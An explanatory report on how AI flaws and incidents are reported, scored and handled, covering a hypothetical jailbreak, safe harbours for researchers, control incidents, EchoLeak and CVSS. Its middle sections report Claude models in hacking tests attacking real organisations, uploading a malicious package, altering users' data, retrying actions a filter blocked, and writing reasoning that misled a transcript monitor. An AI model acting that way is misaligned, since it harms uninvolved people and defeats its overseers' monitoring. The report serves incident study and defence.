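| Description | Rewriting a refused request in a particular style often gets the chatbot to comply |
| How to reproduce it | The 50 test requests, the rewriting method and the settings |
| Policies violated | Each company's ban on using its model for fraud |
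| Tags | Jailbreak; fraud; probably affects other models |
| How often it happens | Rewritten requests: A complied with 31 of 50, B with 22 and C with 9. Plain requests: A complied with 1 of 50, B and C with none |

The last row has no counterpart in the catalogue entry for sudo. A screenshot would prove only that a chatbot wrote a scam message once, perhaps after a thousand refusals. A rate lets the companies judge how serious the flaw is and test again after changing the model. If C's figure fell from 9 to 2, C would have reduced the flaw without removing it. The organisers of a red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 tried this approach. Participants had to support their reports statistically, and an independent panel settled disputes.

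The row for policies is needed because nobody has written an exact specification of what a chatbot should do, so the researcher uses each company's own rules as the standard. If C's rules permitted some of these messages, those messages would be flaws at A but acceptable at C.

Identifying the system in a flaw report takes more than the model's name. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they also need to know the model's version, how the user reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product), and which country the user was in, since laws differ. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

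### Legal protection for outside researchers

To fill in this form, the researcher has asked three chatbots 300 times for help with fraud, which probably breaches all three companies' terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who do it. Terms that prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection can have the same effect.

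The usual remedy in security is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules of engagement. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues want AI developers to make this promise for all kinds of flaw. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they also want protection against punitive account bans, because a researcher without an account can't test the system.

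In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking statute. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne and one of the 34 authors, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Studying whether a chatbot flatters its users, for example, may not count as security research. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

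In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to waive some restrictive terms of service and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. But it covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a researcher tests systems from three companies and only two have adopted the safe harbour, it doesn't protect the work on the third company's system.

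### One report for many companies

Even a well-protected researcher has to work out whom to tell. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms of a dozen affected organisations could take a day or more. But telling only one is risky. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. For example, Google released a model with the training-data flaw after OpenAI had patched it.

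Longpre and Appel propose giving this job to a Disclosure Coordination Center. In the scam-message case, the center would send the report to A, B and C, to makers of apps that use their models, to sites that host similar models and to any relevant government agency. It would also set the publication date and consider requests for more time. Software vulnerability coordinators already do this when one flaw affects several suppliers, but it is never easy. If A fixes its model in two weeks and C needs six months, the center would have to choose between publishing while C's users are still at risk and leaving everyone else uninformed until C is ready.

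Majumdar and colleagues describe how such a centre could tag its reports so that organisations could subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to the tag for its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to the tag for effects on cybersecurity. App makers would have to know which models their products contain, and not all of them do.

### What had been built by late 2026

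The report form is the most developed of the proposals. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and built FLARE-AI, a free website where anyone can write a report about any general-purpose AI system. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required.

Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. If they answer yes to the second question, they also fill in fields on the attacker's aims and resources, details that Bieringer and colleagues found missing from harm-based forms. Reporters must also say whether the flaw involves sexual images of children. Possessing the evidence can be a crime, so the site directs these reporters to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Only one of the 12 older systems gave any guidance on this.

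FLARE-AI opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. At launch, Zhu and colleagues could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Reporters could download the finished report and send it to other recipients themselves. Nobody has yet measured whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs.

One destination for FLARE-AI reports is CERT/CC's existing system for coordinating software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists will review the reports, contact the affected companies where warranted, and issue CVE numbers. An old security institution is therefore doing part of the work intended for the new centre, which counts against the claim that adapting existing systems must fail.

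There was still no dedicated centre for every kind of AI flaw. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, but in February 2026 a senior CISA official described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, as Nextgov reported in *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). That centre would share intelligence about threats, which is a narrower task than covering every kind of flaw. The independent body that Bieringer and colleagues want does not seem to exist either, and Matias and Zhang were still calling for independent incident reporting in October.

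### Duplication, floods of reports and help for attackers

Some security organisations doubt that AI needs institutions of its own. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, through which technology companies share information about threats, objects to the planned US centre. It points out that nobody has set up separate centres for phishing or custom-made malware, which attackers also use. The objection is about threat intelligence, but it applies to flaw reports too, since CERT/CC and several public databases already accept them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues reply that FLARE-AI connects existing systems and does not replace them. This is a good answer for attacks. The better argument for a new institution is that it is less clear which existing one would take responsibility for the wrong dose of painkiller.

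An easy form may also attract too many reports. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI warned that near-identical reports, with slightly different prompts, could flood it. They suggested using software to group reports by meaning. Asking reporters how often a failure occurs should also help, because running 50 trials takes more effort than taking a screenshot. But every extra requirement also discourages some useful reports. Existing forms range from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on MITRE's, and nobody knows which length works best for AI flaws.

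The most serious objection is that reports may help attackers, especially when a flaw has no fix. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unpatched flaws would be a target, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. But the recipients keep copies, and a report sent to twelve organisations can leak from any of them.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 with different rules for different flaws. If a flaw could cause harm soon and has a specific fix, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It puts jailbreaks that work very broadly in this category, although it is doubtful whether many of them have a specific fix. For behaviour such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case. Publicity about a chatbot that manipulates people may help them choose a safer one,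 and secrecy would do little to hinder attackers.

Transluce may also withhold dangerous details altogether, particularly for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. It may give no advance notice to developers that offer researchers no safe harbour.

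## The case for treating the model itself as a source of incidents

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, and the law firm BNH.AI analysed 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved. If that is typical, a definition of an incident that requires an attacker excludes most AI failures.

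The failures that get reported may not be typical, because journalists hear about some kinds far more often than others. A customer who thinks a bank's model refused her a loan because of her race has good reason to call a reporter, but the bank has good reason to keep quiet if thieves fool its fraud model. Musser and colleagues noted that companies rarely disclosed real attacks on their models.

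The unintentional incidents also vary in cause. In-Q-Tel's examples include discrimination, user error and data drift, which happens when the data a model receives stops resembling the data it learned from. User error involves no attacker, but it isn't necessarily the model's fault either. The count ends in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Since then, members of the public have been able to try attacking language models by typing prompts, and agents have become able to do damage that nobody asked for, so the share of failures without attackers could have risen or fallen. The count is good evidence that most AI failures in the news involved no attacker, but it doesn't reliably show what share of all failures they were, or are today.

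### Source and target

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories of AI incident. In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or poisoning its data. In the second, an AI system causes harm although its security is intact. A criminal might misuse it, or it might malfunction, as when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions.

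Five months later, NIST and CISA joined the National Security Agency (NSA) in defining a narrower category, the "SI control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits. These limits are meant to define the task or keep humans able to oversee it.

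The guidance distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or some information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. But a control incident can also happen without a break-in. For example, an agent told to compare prices might pay for an order, or an agent in a factory might move a machine it was only supposed to monitor.

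If an agent acts on a prompt injection, the guidance does not count the action as "uninstructed", because an adversary gave the instruction. It treats backdoors, which are behaviours someone has deliberately planted in a model, the same way. Neither prompt injections nor backdoors count as the primary cause of a control incident.

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an engineer might discover, just before a test starts, that the supposedly sealed test environment is connected to the internet. This is worth recording because it shows a gap in the controls.

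The agencies' category covers only agents that overstep their operator's limits. It leaves out a chatbot that tells a parent the wrong dose of painkiller, or a model that marks down older job applicants. It would probably also exclude many of In-Q-Tel's roughly 160 unintentional incidents, so that count supports a much broader category than the one the agencies created.

Earlier work on AI systems escaping control was mostly about catastrophes. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) considered potentially catastrophic cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separated cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The October guidance also applies to much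 smaller events, including some that stay within the operator's own systems. By then, several of these smaller events had already reached other people's systems.

### Four tests that reached the internet

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first review had missed, and in September it published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intended.

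All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking ability by asking the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data (the "flag") from a target machine. One outside company had built all the exercises. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. In each run, one model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

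- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and attacked it. It downloaded users' data and altered some of it. Four separate runs attacked this company.
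- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and it stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then entered a third party's machine. Over the run it tried to give up seven more times.

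The definition of a control incident fits these cases mainly because it includes implicit limits. The models had instructions to hack something. Anthropic plainly did not want them to attack real companies, but nobody had told the models which systems were off limits.

### What the open connection explains

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents more to how the tests were set up and run than to the models' alignment. Some security specialists agreed. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar saw the same problem as in the Hugging Face case, which he had described as more about containment than about an attacker.

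Much evidence supports this reading. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as planned. Nobody had checked the connection properly or watched the runs closely enough to stop them. The prompts lacked the rules of engagement that a human red team would insist on before starting. They also gave the models a false statement about their surroundings, which made it easier to mistake a real website for part of the exercise.

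The remedies are also mostly familiar to security teams. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that outside testers verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and monitor runs as they happen. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. A less familiar recommendation is to word limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may turn out to be false.

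Better test design might have prevented some of the harm even with the connection open. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where its target disappeared, this time telling the model that it could end an unworkable task without penalty. The model abandoned the task within four turns in every replay.

### What the models did with it

An open connection let the models reach strangers' systems, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them. In the reasoning it wrote before acting, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions to other copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

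Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading the package, and added signs that the system was real. The model acknowledged that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

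Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, so more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched that system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Closing the connection would have prevented both incidents, but a developer trying to correct the models would have two different errors to fix.

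After these experiments, Anthropic now attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a task. It also regrets making strong claims in July about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude had said. The research model had stopped on its own, which seemed a hopeful sign in July. That sign now looks weaker, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

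The best evidence that the model matters comes from giving different models the same kind of exercise. Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The exact rates deserve caution, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and, when the models concluded that they were in a simulation, they were right. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large gap to the test environment.

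A decision made during training may be part of the explanation. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on some tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, although it has not found a definite root cause. An investigator who examined only the test network would not have discovered that decision.

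The cybertesting incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot be blamed on a misconfiguration that left a connection open, because AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A security specialist could fairly reply that giving an unfiltered hacking model open internet access was itself the mistake, and AISI no longer does so as standard.

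The frequency of such behaviour is hard to estimate. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Most of those transcripts offered little opportunity for such an incident, because the first stage of the search found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them, and far fewer involved an instruction to hack anything. AISI's 9 in 43 comes from a situation much more likely to produce the behaviour. Neither figure is a good estimate for an agent doing office work, where Anthropic thinks these failures are unlikely.

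Most of this evidence comes from the company whose models were responsible. The company's revised account is more critical of those models than its first, which adds to its credibility. The company has also agreed to an independent investigation by the AI evaluator METR, with access to transcripts and staff.

### The ten practices

The October guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives part of the reason for starting with them, warning that risks now emerge during AI development, before release. The guidance has ten voluntary practices in five stages. The last column of the table below draws on the guidance for the first stage and on Anthropic's incidents for the later ones.

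| Stage | Practices | Ordinary security | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of the organisation and its staff | Restrict access; rehearse the response | State the agent's limits; restrict its ability to copy itself |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. validate and secure the monitors | Keep logs and raise alerts | The model's reasoning may mislead the monitor |
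| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. mitigate and shut down the activity | Preserve logs; contain the incident | Investigators can replay the run; the agent may try to get around a block |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Close the gap; restore clean systems | A clean copy of the model has the same tendencies |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. notify government; 10. share information publicly | Tell those affected, and the authorities where required | The operator may have to find victims who haven't noticed anything |

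NIST, NSA and CISA present the practices as an extension of existing security guidance, which they cite throughout, including in nine of the ten recommendations under the first practice. The exception is the advice to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits. Anthropic's prompts had not stated these clearly.

Some of the nine recommendations would still surprise a network administrator. Operators should close off channels that an agent could use to copy its own weights or run a model unmonitored, and limit communication between agents so that they can't coordinate without permission. Operators should design their controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in them. They should use AI to red-team those controls only where an agent that strays out of scope could not harm critical systems.

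Anthropic's tests show why the fourth practice, validating the monitors, is needed. One of its monitors is a model that reads transcripts after the event and flags dangerous actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the transcript included Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it had caused.

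Stopping an agent can also take more than one attempt. Anthropic tested a filter, taken from one of its coding products, that rejects dangerous actions but leaves the agent running. The filter would have rejected 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In replays, the model often responded to a rejection with a similar action, which the filter also rejected. The filter would have rejected only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal exercise.

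Recovery is the step that differs most from ordinary practice. After the sudo attack, an administrator could install the repaired version and test that the fault was gone. But an operator who reloads Mythos 5 from a clean copy gets a model with the same tendencies, and only its developer can retrain it. The seventh practice is therefore to strengthen containment before the agent resumes.

Developers have begun to investigate the model's part in such events separately. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, includes guidelines for investigating "misalignment incidents" alongside those for technical safeguards and operations. NIST seems likely to update its general incident guidance and explore new resources for model developers, both of which its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work.

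### Is this insider threat under a new name?

Companies have always had to deal with employees who misuse legitimate access, and Sinha and colleagues compared misbehaving agents to these insiders. The statutory definition of an incident, which CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* quote, seems to allow the comparison, because it includes violations of security and acceptable-use policies and doesn't mention an outside attacker. An agent that leaves its test environment would usually violate one of those policies, so a security team could reasonably doubt that it needs another category.

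NIST, NSA and CISA answer that the two kinds of incident overlap but are not the same, since a control incident may involve an unauthorised payment or a moving machine without involving computer security. This only partly answers the objection, because companies also have procedures for employees who make unauthorised payments, even if the security team doesn't run them.

The comparison between a model and a human insider stops holding once an investigation starts. If a bank catches a clerk stealing, other banks have no reason to suspect their own clerks, but if a model oversteps its limits at one bank, every other organisation using that model is relying on nearly the same system. The bank can't question the model as it would a person and expect a reliable account, but the developer can replay the incident hundreds of times with one detail changed, as Anthropic did. The cause may also lie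 in training done by another company months earlier. Insider-threat programmes offer good ideas for restricting and logging what agents do, but much less help in finding out why a model behaved as it did or in correcting it.

### One fragility in two categories

Excluding prompt injection is harder to defend. The assistant that forwards a confidential contract to an outsider might have followed a hidden instruction in an email, or it might have wrongly concluded that the outsider was a party to the deal. In both cases the same document leaked and the model failed to check whether the recipient was allowed to have it. Restricting the email tool would have prevented either leak. But under the exclusion only the second is a control incident, and the company may not know which occurred until somebody reads the logs.

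The two failures may share a weakness as well as a result. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into Mythos 5's run, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three turns of its own activity came afterward. The operator's instruction became less effective when other text followed it, and prompt injection also depends on other text overriding the operator's instructions. This resemblance suggests a common weakness but doesn't prove one.

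The best reason to keep the categories apart is that the next steps differ. If there was a hidden instruction, somebody wrote it and may be sending it to other companies, so the team has to search for more copies and warn others. If there wasn't, warning people about an attacker would waste their time, and the developer needs to know that the model does this without being told to. Combining the two categories would also make it impossible to tell how often agents overstep their limits without outside influence.

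The guidance leaves some room for mixed cases, because it says only that an injection is not the *primary* cause of a control incident. If the hidden instruction asked for one contract and the assistant sent the whole folder, the model arguably leaked the other files on its own. A company could record what triggered each event separately from what the model did wrong. The security team would still know when to look for an attacker, and the developer would see both leaks as examples of the same mistake.

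## Can AI flaws be listed, scored and fixed like software bugs?

The catalogue entry for the sudo fault was useful because the fault was in known versions of a named product, and Todd Miller was responsible for that product. It also helped that anyone could run a test that showed the fault, security staff could use its CVSS score to compare it with other faults, and Miller could write a patch that removed it.

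Some AI flaws can be handled fairly well as software bugs. EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in a Microsoft product, got a CVE number, a score and a fix. A jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots is much harder to list, and it is doubtful whether it belongs in the CVE catalogue.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and messages. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending an employee an email with instructions for Copilot hidden in ordinary-looking text. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential information to the sender, even if the employee hadn't clicked on anything.

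Coordinated disclosure worked much as it had for sudo. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) states that Aim reported the flaw privately in January, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June, when the entry for CVE-2025-32711 appeared. Microsoft knew of no customer whose data an attacker had stolen this way.

For comparison, in the invented jailbreak from the discussion of report forms, rewriting a request in a certain style got chatbots from companies A, B and C to write scam messages in 31, 22 and 9 of 50 attempts, respectively.

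### Product, owner and test

The EchoLeak entry, which the public database GCVE (2025) reproduces in full, lists the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a dash in place of the version number. A tag marks Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service", meaning it runs only on the supplier's servers. Customers can't choose a version, and Microsoft's fix reached all of them at once. Administrators could use the sudo entry to find out which machines to update, but they have nothing to install for EchoLeak. The entry still gives the flaw a common name, and a company investigating an old leak would know to consider it.

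Tools built around the catalogue don't work well for such entries. On 16 November 2026, the same record included a forecast of about a 7% chance that somebody would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. That was higher than for 94% of the vulnerabilities with a forecast, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier. This problem comes from hosting, so it could affect any cloud service, including those that run many of the most widely used AI models.

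EchoLeak had a clear owner in Microsoft, which makes Copilot and can assign CVE numbers to its own products, so it could name, score and repair the flaw itself. The scam-message jailbreak has at least three owners, and secrecy about their models may prevent anyone from finding out whether the flaw has the same cause in each one.

It is also unclear how many entries the jailbreak would need. Under the CVE Program's rules, products that share vulnerable code get one number, and otherwise each product should normally get its own. If A, B and C trained their models separately, the jailbreak would need three numbers, plus one for every other separately trained model it turned out to work on. An app built on A's model would share A's number.

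The rules also recommend separate numbers for vulnerabilities that a supplier could fix independently. This was easy to judge for sudo, because one small change to the code removed the fault. But nobody can be sure in advance whether training a model to resist one style of rewording will also help it resist a slightly different one. Under the rules, an assigner who is uncertain should use a single number. These judgements may soon matter more, because the board planned in September to turn the principle of one vulnerability per number from a recommendation into a requirement, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

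Testing is a problem in both cases. Outsiders have been unable to repeat Aim's attack since May 2025 because they don't have the old version of Copilot. They can repeat the jailbreak as long as the companies leave their models unchanged, but the result is a success rate, and the catalogue has no standard field for one.

### Two scores for EchoLeak

A CVSS base score depends on eight choices. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) both scored EchoLeak with CVSS 3.1 and disagreed on two of the eight. The last column shows how a scorer might try to apply the same choices to the jailbreak.

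| What the scorer decides | EchoLeak, Microsoft | EchoLeak, NVD | Scam-message jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where must the attacker be? | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity: does it need special conditions? | Low | Low | Probably low, since the attacker can keep trying |
| Privileges required: what access must the attacker already have? | None | None | Low (an ordinary account) |
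| User interaction: must someone else take part? | None | None | None |
| Scope: does the damage go beyond the vulnerable component? | Changed (yes) | Unchanged (no) | Unchanged, though the harm falls on outsiders |
| Confidentiality: how much information leaks? | High | High | None |
| Integrity: how much can the attacker alter? | Low | None | None, low or high |
| Availability: how much does service suffer? | None | None | None |
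| **Score** | **9.3, critical** | **7.5, high** | **0.0, 4.3 or 6.5** |

Each choice has a numerical value. The first four produce a figure for how easy the attack is, which for EchoLeak is 3.9, the highest possible. The choices about damage produce a second figure, which is 3.6 for NVD and 4.7 for Microsoft. NVD's score is the sum, 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Microsoft also judged that the scope had changed, so the formula multiplies its sum by 1.08, and 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) rounds to 9.3. The change of scope alone would have raised NVD's 7.5 to 8.6, and the small loss of integrity accounts for the rest of the difference.

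The disagreement over scope is understandable because it depends on whether Copilot and the mailbox it searches are separate components or parts of one service. An attack on Copilot that exposes the mailbox has spread to another component only if the two are separate. On integrity, Microsoft may have counted the outsider's influence over Copilot's answer as a slight loss, but the record doesn't explain either choice. Scorers also disagree about ordinary software, so two different scores don't prove that CVSS fails for AI.

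Attack complexity is harder to apply to AI models. "Low" means that an attacker can expect repeated success. That definition suits a program that does the same thing every time better than it suits a model. "Low" seems fair for EchoLeak because an attacker can send more than one email, but the score would be the same whether the attack worked nine times in ten or one time in ten.

EchoLeak can be scored because it leads to data theft, which CVSS was designed to measure. CVSS can also score injections that let an attacker change something. Intruder, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists another injection flaw in Copilot that permits tampering. That flaw also scores 7.5, but for a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality.

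### Scoring a jailbreak

In the scam-message jailbreak, the attacker logs in with an ordinary account and types a request. The attack exposes no secrets, alters no stored data, and doesn't interrupt the service for other users. A scorer who therefore enters "none" for confidentiality, integrity and availability will get 0.0, because the formula gives zero to any flaw with no impact on those properties.

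Another scorer might argue that a chatbot's refusals are part of its integrity, since its developer trained it to refuse. For an attack with low complexity that requires an ordinary account and leaves the scope unchanged, a low loss of integrity would give a score of 4.3 and a high loss 6.5. CVSS is little help in choosing between the two, because it defines integrity in terms of information that an attacker can modify.

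Even if scorers agreed on a reading, the score would leave out most of what makes a jailbreak serious. The people who lose money to the scam are not using the chatbot, and none of the eight choices is about them. A jailbreak that produces insults could have the same codes as one that produces instructions for a chemical weapon. The jailbreak works more than three times as often on A's model as on C's, but the score would probably be the same for both models.

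*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that four companies' disclosure policies include their own severity scales for AI. Microsoft's is a separate table of severity levels for common types of AI vulnerability. Google assesses both the likely impact of an attack and its probability, which comes closer to measuring risk than CVSS does. These scales help a company decide which flaws to fix first and how much to pay the people who report them, but a customer comparing two companies' jailbreak problems needs a scale that both companies use.

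### What Microsoft's fix left in place

Microsoft closed the route that EchoLeak used. Reddy and Gujral report that the company began removing certain kinds of links and images from outside content. It reportedly also added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These changes to the software around the model make it harder for an attacker's text to reach the model or for stolen data to leave, but they don't stop the model from mistaking text in an email for an instruction.

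That last problem may be permanent because, as David C explained in comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. A conventional computer handles the two differently, so engineers can properly repair SQL injection and several other old faults in which the computer treats an attacker's data as instructions. Some processors, for example, can tag memory according to its purpose.

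Filters can't supply the boundary that a language model lacks. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword it endlessly. David C therefore warns buyers about any product whose maker promises to "stop" prompt injection. Security teams should plan for the risk that remains after they have done everything they can, and a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

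SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better designs. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications, with no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

Later cases fit this account. In October 2025, four months after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft published CVE-2025-59252, which GCVE lists as another command injection that could leak information from Copilot in Word. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent search a user's inbox and send what it found to an attacker. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed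 it in early August. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's security software might not have detected the leak.

This does not mean that the EchoLeak fix failed. The Word entry is too short to show how much the two flaws had in common, and ordinary programs also have repeated bugs of the same type. But the pattern is what one would expect if each fix blocks one route of attack and leaves the model's weakness in place.

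These cases are also little evidence of whether fixes to models themselves last. If retraining cut C's rate for the scam-message jailbreak from 9 in 50 to 2 in 50, C still couldn't honestly list the new model as the fixed version. The remaining rate may also rise once attackers adjust their wording to the new model. When a fix is incomplete, the CVE rules let an assigner treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability or keep using the old number. Either would be awkward for a flaw whose rate rises and falls as models change.

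### Types of attack and vulnerable products

Sinha and colleagues reply with precedents from ordinary security. One is the Spectre faults, which arise because modern processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and starting on them early. Another is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about which internet addresses they can reach. It is inherently insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers patch against known attacks, make other attacks harder, and add defences around the weak part.

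Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable AI attack as a class, like a type in the CWE catalogue, and each specific implementation as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry. For example, prompt injection would be a class and EchoLeak a vulnerability within it. They expect such flaws to need longer disclosure periods than usual and coordination among more organisations.

This answers much of David C's argument, because Microsoft can fix a particular prompt injection flaw in Copilot even if prompt injection as a type is incurable. The CVE rules already apply a similar idea to products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functions. Each product that uses those functions insecurely gets its own CVE number if there is a secure way to use them; otherwise, one number covers all the products. David C's advice to limit what a model can do suggests that some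 ways of using a model are at least safer than others, which favours separate numbers.

But the scheme works only if suppliers use the right class, and EchoLeak shows that they may not. CWE has a class for prompt injection, CWE-1427, which a researcher at the security firm Praetorian submitted in June 2024, according to CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. EchoLeak is not listed under it. An older copy of EchoLeak's entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), uses the class for command injection, CWE-77, and the current entry uses CWE-74, which covers injection in general. Anyone counting prompt injections by searching for CWE-1427 would miss EchoLeak.

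The older types also describe the problem badly, because both refer to a failure to neutralise "special elements", such as the quotation mark that ends text in SQL. Prompt injection needs no special elements, since a model may take any ordinary sentence as an instruction. A programmer who read only the type's name might look for characters to filter out, which is the mistake David C wants to prevent.

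The jailbreak fits the scheme less well. The type of attack is easy to describe, and each company's chatbot could be an instance. But people record instances to help somebody deal with them. Microsoft could change what Copilot did with outside emails, whereas A's chatbot does its damage by writing a message, which is its ordinary job.

### Which flaws get a CVE number

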